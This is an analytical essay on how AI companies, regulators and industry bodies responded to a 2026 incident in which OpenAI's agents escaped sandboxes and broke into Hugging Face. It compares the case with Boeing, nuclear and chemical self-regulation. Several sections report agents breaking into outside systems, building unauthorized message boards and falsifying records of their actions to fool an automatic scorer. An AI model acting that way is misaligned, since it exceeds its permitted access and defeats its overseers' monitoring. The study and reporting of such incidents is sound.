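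Anthropic has also made sacrifices that a company interested only in staying ahead would avoid. Zarkesh credits it with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Anthropic's filing for investors suggests that the company would give up less. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will let the evaluators in on its own but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies write such documents to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so the filing may understate what Anthropic's leaders would give up. It still matters because new shareholders and employees will take it as a description of the company they are joining.

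### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement in full. In it, he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

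Coxon's comparison fits Zarkesh's account, though he based it on only about four months at Anthropic. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left about two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to be polite or to exaggerate Anthropic's prospects.

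Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree on the danger but disagree on whether a worried person does more good by staying.

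Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. In an essay published on 3 October, Robinson argued that frontier developers need something like the rigour of a nuclear plant, and that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch without taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

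Five days later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also wants some of these staff to join him at LawZero, a non-profit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

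### What a company loses when critics leave

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes the choice these people faced. Members of a failing organization can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained the loudest. But a credible threat to leave can make complaints harder to ignore, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

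Hirschman also saw that people can't fully exit an organization whose output affects everybody. A researcher who quits OpenAI still has to live with what its models do. This is a good reason to stay and argue, but it can also keep someone from ever leaving, since the worse things get, the more important it seems to have a careful person at the company.

Staying helps only if managers act on what they hear. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over several years. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews, reports that some said leaders listened earnestly and promised changes but did not make them. People who have already quit are more likely than others to remember their warnings as wasted, and nobody has interviewed a comparable group who stayed. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers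 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Even if justified, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about raising concerns.

When an employee leaves, a company trying to learn from an incident immediately loses someone who might have classified the next warning differently. Someone like Robinson, who had worked on a dozen launches, could have compared a new failure with earlier ones. The remaining staff will also agree with one another more, which makes decisions quicker and mistaken assumptions harder to spot. Zarkesh recognized the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving, when conversations with people at other companies and in the wider safety field changed their mind. A company benefits from that kind of learning only if its remaining staff are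 willing to listen to people who have left.

So far the public resignations seem to have led more people inside Anthropic to speak up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that earlier leavers had given similar warnings, but that this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warnings. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, lists the Hugging Face attack among the events that made people more receptive than they had been to earlier warnings. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views.

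This kind of attention puts pressure on a company but does little to help it find a fault. Benton's move may help developers learn more, because METR examines their systems and can publish what it finds. Benton wants stricter rules for reporting incidents and near misses, and wants companies to let independent assessors check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. An evaluator who knows from experience how a safety team works will know better which records to ask for, but will still depend on the company to provide them.

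## Pressure from competitors

After an incident, a company may continue development even if its leaders and staff want to stop, because they expect a rival to overtake them in the meantime. Employees of frontier developers have described this pressure. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July statement by senior staff, apparently the same one, on the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

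Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The comparison is convenient for the companies because it makes a decision to continue development look forced. The strength of the pressure depends on how close the rivals are and what a pause would achieve.

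### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a race can lead teams to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

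Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. A team does not care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to the maximum of 1. If every team knows how capable all the teams are, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner uses its whole lead on precautions and still runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

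The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, meaning the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race between AI teams is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other and, in most cases, when there are fewer of them. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. AI developers know their own capabilities and some of their rivals', since they publish their test scores but keep their unreleased models secret.

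In the model, there is a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and the leader changes. A disaster in the model also harms every team equally, though in practice a break-in can hurt the company responsible and help its rivals. Most importantly, the teams choose their safety level once and get no warning before the disaster. The model gives a reason to expect too little caution before an incident, but it can't help a company decide how long to stop after one.

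### The price of a pause

A rough calculation can help with that decision. Suppose a company loses the value of leading, V, if a rival overtakes it during a pause, and that the chance of this in any week is h. The company should pause for T weeks if the expected harm it avoids for itself is greater than:

(1 − e^(−hT)) × V

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the part in brackets is the chance that a rival overtakes the company during the T weeks.

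In an example with invented numbers, leading is worth $50 billion to a company, and its chance of being overtaken is 2 percent a week. A repeat of the incident would cost the company another $50 billion, and a pause of any length makes a repeat five percentage points less likely. The pause is therefore worth 0.05 × $50 billion, or $2.5 billion.

| Length of pause | Cost if h is 0.02 | Cost if h is 0.002 | Gain |
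|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 weeks | $10.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion |

A company with rivals close behind benefits only from a short pause and should resume work after about two and a half weeks. If its risk of being overtaken were a tenth as large, it could stop for almost six months before the losses outweighed the gains. Two companies with the same beliefs and the same fear of another accident could therefore behave quite differently because one has a safer lead.

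The biggest omission is harm to outsiders. If a repeat incident would also cost other people $200 billion, the same five-point reduction in its probability is worth $12.5 billion in total. That is more than the twelve-week pause costs, but the company counts only its own $2.5 billion and resumes work. The pause is even more worthwhile for society because much of the value a company loses when it is overtaken goes to the rival.

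Longer pauses can also achieve more than shorter ones. Engineers can close a known hole in two weeks, but finding out why a model keeps looking for holes, and retraining it, may take months. At the higher rate, a twelve-week pause would pay for itself if it made a repeat incident at least 22 percentage points less likely. A company that expects only a small benefit from a longer pause may not have planned useful work for that time.

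The calculation can also exaggerate the cost, since a company that loses its lead in September may have it back by December.

Finally, h depends on what rivals do. If the nearest rival also pauses, the leader risks little by waiting. But the rival has an incentive to keep working, since doing so during the leader's twelve-week pause gives it a 21 percent chance of taking a position worth $50 billion. In this example, a joint pause benefits the leader much more than the follower, so outsiders monitoring the pause should watch the follower most closely.

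### Boeing and Airbus

Boeing's 737 MAX is a familiar example of competition leading to disaster, though the rivalry with Airbus explains some of Boeing's decisions better than others. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737, which dates from the 1960s. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, and its board approved the plan the next month.

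The 737 MAX's new engines were so large that Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up, which could tip the nose upwards in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, since this would save airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required the training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule.

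On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and began to rewrite the software. In December, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. That month, Boeing's board raised the dividend by 20 percent and authorized $20 billion of share buybacks.

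On 10 March 2019, Boeing's MCAS flight-control software caused an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX to crash, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. In 2019, Airbus delivered 863 aircraft, while Boeing delivered 380.

Competition clearly influenced the design, but it is a weaker explanation for why Boeing kept the plane flying during the four and a half months between the crashes. Airbus had already sold several years' production of the A320neo, so an airline annoyed by a short grounding could not simply switch to Airbus. Boeing could therefore have stopped with little risk of being overtaken (a low h in the calculation above). It seems instead to have underestimated the danger of continuing to fly. Fifteen crashes in 45 years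 averages one every three years, which may have made a fix within months look fast enough.

An AI developer's customers can switch suppliers much more easily than an airline can. Many businesses already use several companies' models and can send more of their work to a competitor the same day. A developer therefore has more reason than Boeing to fear a short pause, and can just as easily misjudge the risk of carrying on.

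### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers account for competition in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it. But a clause on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

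Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version of its policy, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Laird reported in PC Gamer that the new policy "separates out our recommendations for the industry at large" from what Anthropic can achieve alone. According to Time magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders both believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise is strongest when a pause would least harm the company's competitive position. It also gives a company unsure of its position a reason to conclude that it is not leading.

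There is a reasonable argument for such clauses when the danger is misuse, because refusing to give criminals hacking help achieves less if they can get it from a rival's unprotected model. The argument does not apply when a company's own agents escape from a test. A rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's sandboxes more secure, and a break-in by a second company's agents adds to the harm of the first. A framework could therefore let a company adjust its release rules in response to rivals but keep its containment rules fixed.

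OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra in August and promised to rewrite the framework. Whether the new version keeps the marginal-risk clause for containment will be a fair indication of how much the incident changed the company's thinking.

### What rivals did while OpenAI paused

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause in reinforcement learning, its closest rival, Anthropic, published a risk report. Anthropic argued that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary as long as it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, though it did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time.

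On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) pointed out the contrast with the company's earlier statement. If the pause had ended by then and "several" means at least three, it began by 10 August, before the risk report came out. Anthropic would then have been acting more cautiously than it said publicly.

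Anthropic may have paused some training because of its own incidents rather than OpenAI's example. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems, and a fourth in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI employee Roon suggested another cause, asking whether the two pauses were a "success story" for the employees' statement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the companies were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

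Meta disclosed on 5 August that a model it had recently released had broken into another organization's computer system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). But Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a pause, which means that Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had announced none by 2 September. Anthropic kept its own pause quiet for weeks, so some of these companies may also have paused without announcing it.

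On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four companies had set aside years of feuding in nine hours. None of the four companies is Chinese. A company that endorses a slower pace gives up nothing until it delays a model, so the agreement by itself was at most a symbolic response.

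OpenAI gave up more with its next decision, when it paused training a second time after its agents escaped from a sandbox again on the weekend of 19 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI was in a good position to pause. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, as Ruberry reported, considered it better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Its main rivals had also just endorsed a slower pace. The calculation above would predict a pause by a company with a new lead and less fear of losing it, though the escape alone may have been reason enough.

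### How large the gaps are

The Trump administration wants American developers to outpace Chinese ones, according to Huamani. A pause would let Chinese developers overtake them only if it lasted about as long as the American lead, and that lead is hard to measure from outside.

It is also unclear how far apart OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are, and a single release can erase a lead among them. OpenAI's claim that Astra had passed Anthropic's best applied only to models on sale, and Anthropic had not released the stronger Model 2.

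The formula above treats every week of a pause as equally risky. This overstates the risk of a short pause when the rival is far behind, because the danger grows only as the rival closes the gap. If the best Chinese models are several months behind, fear of Chinese competition is a poor reason to refuse a two-week pause, but it becomes a serious reason as the pause approaches the length of the lead. For shorter pauses, the competitors that matter are mostly in California, and they could in principle agree to pause together.

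### The antitrust dispute

Anthropic had suggested a coordinated pause earlier in 2026, warning that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*). In June, Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent such an agreement.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. Good intentions are a weak defence for a joint decision. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, and the court replied that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

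In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers or "at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products. According to Huamani, they argue that the public exchange of 12 September was an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They oppose a private deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but do not object to any company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation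 or an exemption.

The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Rivals do not break the law merely by acting alike, and four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything. But the speed of the replies helps the subscribers, because a proposal that three rivals accept within hours looks more like a deal than four separate decisions would.

Whoever wins, the case could make it harder for developers to coordinate after the next incident. A developer that has paused would want to know whether its rivals have paused too and when they plan to resume, but its lawyers will least want it to ask those questions. Sharing a method for securing sandboxes is much safer legally than sharing a training schedule. Altman's answer is still open to every company, since none of them needs permission to pause alone. An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for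 now. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

### When caution pays

A pause may attract customers to the developer, although the argument so far assumes that it helps competitors. It may particularly appeal to businesses that give AI agents access to their own systems, because they would be in trouble if an agent attacked someone else's. Investors may also prefer a delay to another lawsuit.

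On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only a few weeks, rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

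A rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution. With the invented numbers used earlier, a six-week pause costs about $5.7 billion at the higher rate. That is roughly 0.6 percent of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic earlier in the year, and a share price can move that much in a day for unrelated reasons. In the same essay, Amodei also called for laws to slow all frontier AI developers, so some investors may have expected rivals to slow down too. Others may have concluded that Anthropic's unreleased models must be very good. The rise does make it harder for a chief executive to claim that investors always punish a delay.

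Rivals may also stop because they fear the same accident. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to the environments they used for reinforcement learning. When companies train models in similar ways, an escape at one is evidence that the others are at risk too. In the summer of 2026, the developers were therefore more like the San Francisco hospitals, which the strike hit all at once, than like a single firm in trouble. Anthropic's pause overlapped with at least part of OpenAI's response, so OpenAI lost less ground to a competitor, even if neither company planned it.

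But this protection is unreliable. Anthropic announced its pause only afterwards, so OpenAI could not have counted on it when deciding how long to wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company can take a rival's pause into account only if it hears about the pause in time and can check that it is real.

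## Pressure from governments, courts and industry bodies

A developer that has paused can't inspect a rival to check whether the rival has paused too, but governments and courts can demand records and order companies to change their practices. An industry body can send in inspectors if its members agree. Companies often respond to such pressure with a new policy. The policy is more likely to change daily work if outsiders can see that work and punish a company that ignores its own rules.

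### Policies written for outsiders

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why many organizations have formal rules that bear little relation to what their staff do. (A different Meyer studied the hospital strike.) They argued that organizations adopt the policies and departments that regulators, funders and the public expect, because having them brings trust and money. If the policies get in the way of the work, managers keep the two apart by leaving goals vague, avoiding close inspection and relying on staff to sort out problems informally. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

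Decoupling lets a symbolic response last for years without anyone lying. For example, a developer might create a review board after a senator complains about its risky experiments. The board meets monthly, but engineers start experiments every day and send it a form afterwards. Its members may take the job seriously, and the senator can read the minutes, but the experiments stay the same.

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second kind of decoupling, in which staff follow a policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. A developer could file every incident report on time and learn nothing from them. Inspectors may find this kind harder to spot because the records are in order.

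### Three Mile Island and the operators' own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted stricter regulation and also told plant operators to set and police their own standards. Two months after the commission's report, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

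*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes INPO's inspections. INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more weeks writing up and reviewing its findings. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit and could take what they learned back with them.

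INPO rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it shows them once a year to the assembled chief executives, with names attached. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how strongly this embarrassed the executives whose plants did badly. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can also cost money.

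INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, but its criticism had much more effect once the plant was shut and losing money. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

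American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 91 percent in 2010. The typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but by the 2000s it usually went a whole year without doing so. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed to these improvements, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

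INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the hole was growing. The blogger Devanney calls INPO a monopoly obsessed with paperwork and objects that its fees are about as large as a plant's liability insurance premium.

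### Bhopal and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies found that the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It included more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution and emergency planning, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently fell short, but through the 1990s it never did.

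King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. The number of firms in the programme rose from 130 to 160 over that period. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, weighting chemicals by toxicity. They then measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate, and how the gap changed from year to year.

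Firms that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

The result is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that if companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. They corrected for this by predicting which firms would join from facts about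 each firm's other plants, such as how strictly regulators treated them. They still found no reduction in pollution among members, and in some versions of the analysis, members' air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to similar plants.

The evidence is more favourable for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method put the figure at only 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15 percent from the same starting point. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents than pollution because an explosion damages their own plants, while pollution mostly harms other people.

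The association later tightened the programme and, from 2005, required an outside body to certify every member. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents on average. This may be because a certifier can confirm that a company has a safety system without finding out how well it works.

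Responsible Care did help its members with investors. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies' share prices. This is a warning about decoupling, because investors became calmer even though members were not cutting pollution any faster.

### The AI industry's own body

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025 to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share three kinds of information: flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety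 and security.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities | 130 to 160 chemical firms | Six companies in the sharing agreement |
| Who checks them | About 20 inspectors, many from other utilities | Each company checks itself | No inspections |
| Who compares the results | All the chief executives, and the insurer | The trade association | No ratings |
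| Pressure on a bad performer | Embarrassment, higher premiums, the NRC | Embarrassment, and a threat of expulsion | Little beyond reputation |
| Specialist regulator | The NRC, which can close a plant | None tied to the programme | None in the United States |

Two programmes aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered most. The regulator may well have, because purely voluntary schemes have failed elsewhere too. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, then ended it in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed" after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market. But King and Lenox note that nuclear operators also had unusually little reason to compete, because regulation limited competition between them. AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete hard, and antitrust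 law makes some kinds of cooperation risky.

The forum says its sharing has led to concrete improvements, but its account gives no examples. A tendency to cheat does not fit neatly into any of its three categories, although a dangerous degree of autonomy would. That could be a serious gap because, as Wijk and colleagues note, agents at more than one company have built unauthorized message boards. OpenAI had seen one in May 2026, and a warning could have prompted other developers to look for them.

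### The duty to report

Since 2025, governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. California's rules come from its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's from its RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds the deadlines in the table.

| | California | New York | European Union |
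|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

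A $1 million fine equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the company would be nearly $400 million, which is large enough that managers would notice it.

The definitions of an incident matter more than the fines. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of these. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether this category applied.

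The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a model of this kind, so the Act's rules on general-purpose models would not have covered it.

Reporting deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have required OpenAI to act on the message boards its staff saw in May and June. A duty to report near misses would have required someone to decide in June whether the alert was a near miss.

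The Frontier Model Forum opposes such a duty because it believes too many minor reports would make the important ones easy to miss, and that companies will share early warnings more freely if sharing is voluntary. The first concern is reasonable, given how many alerts a developer's staff already handle. The second is convenient for the forum's members, who would decide for themselves what to share. According to The Decoder, METR proposes a compromise in which companies would log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

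### Six days inside OpenAI

The August report by Wijk and colleagues is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn when a developer invites them to investigate. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to that model.

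OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's planned repairs would be enough. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of these terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version, and cut some details of how the research model was trained. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

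The original plan was a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, in mid-August, they got 1,196 transcripts, which covered nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. Jackson and Ford report that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on that last visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but if it had stopped at two days, the public would have had a less accurate account without being able to know it was less accurate.

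The investigators also wrote that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

Three people on site for six days amounts to 18 person-days of work. An INPO team of 20 spends about 200 person-days on a routine visit to a nuclear plant.

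Even with more time, an outside monitor can miss risks it was not assigned to check. After the Texas City explosion, BP appointed an independent expert to check reforms at its refineries. According to the expert's report for 2009, quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*, BP had met virtually all of that year's milestones on schedule, though much work remained. The Macondo well, which blew out in April 2010, was offshore and therefore outside the expert's review.

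### The June withdrawal

A government can itself disrupt an AI developer's work. On 12 June 2026, a month before the break-in, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could restore them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

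The withdrawal was more like the 1975 doctors' strike than the break-in was, because it came from outside and ended within weeks. But it affected only Anthropic, and its rivals could keep selling their best models.

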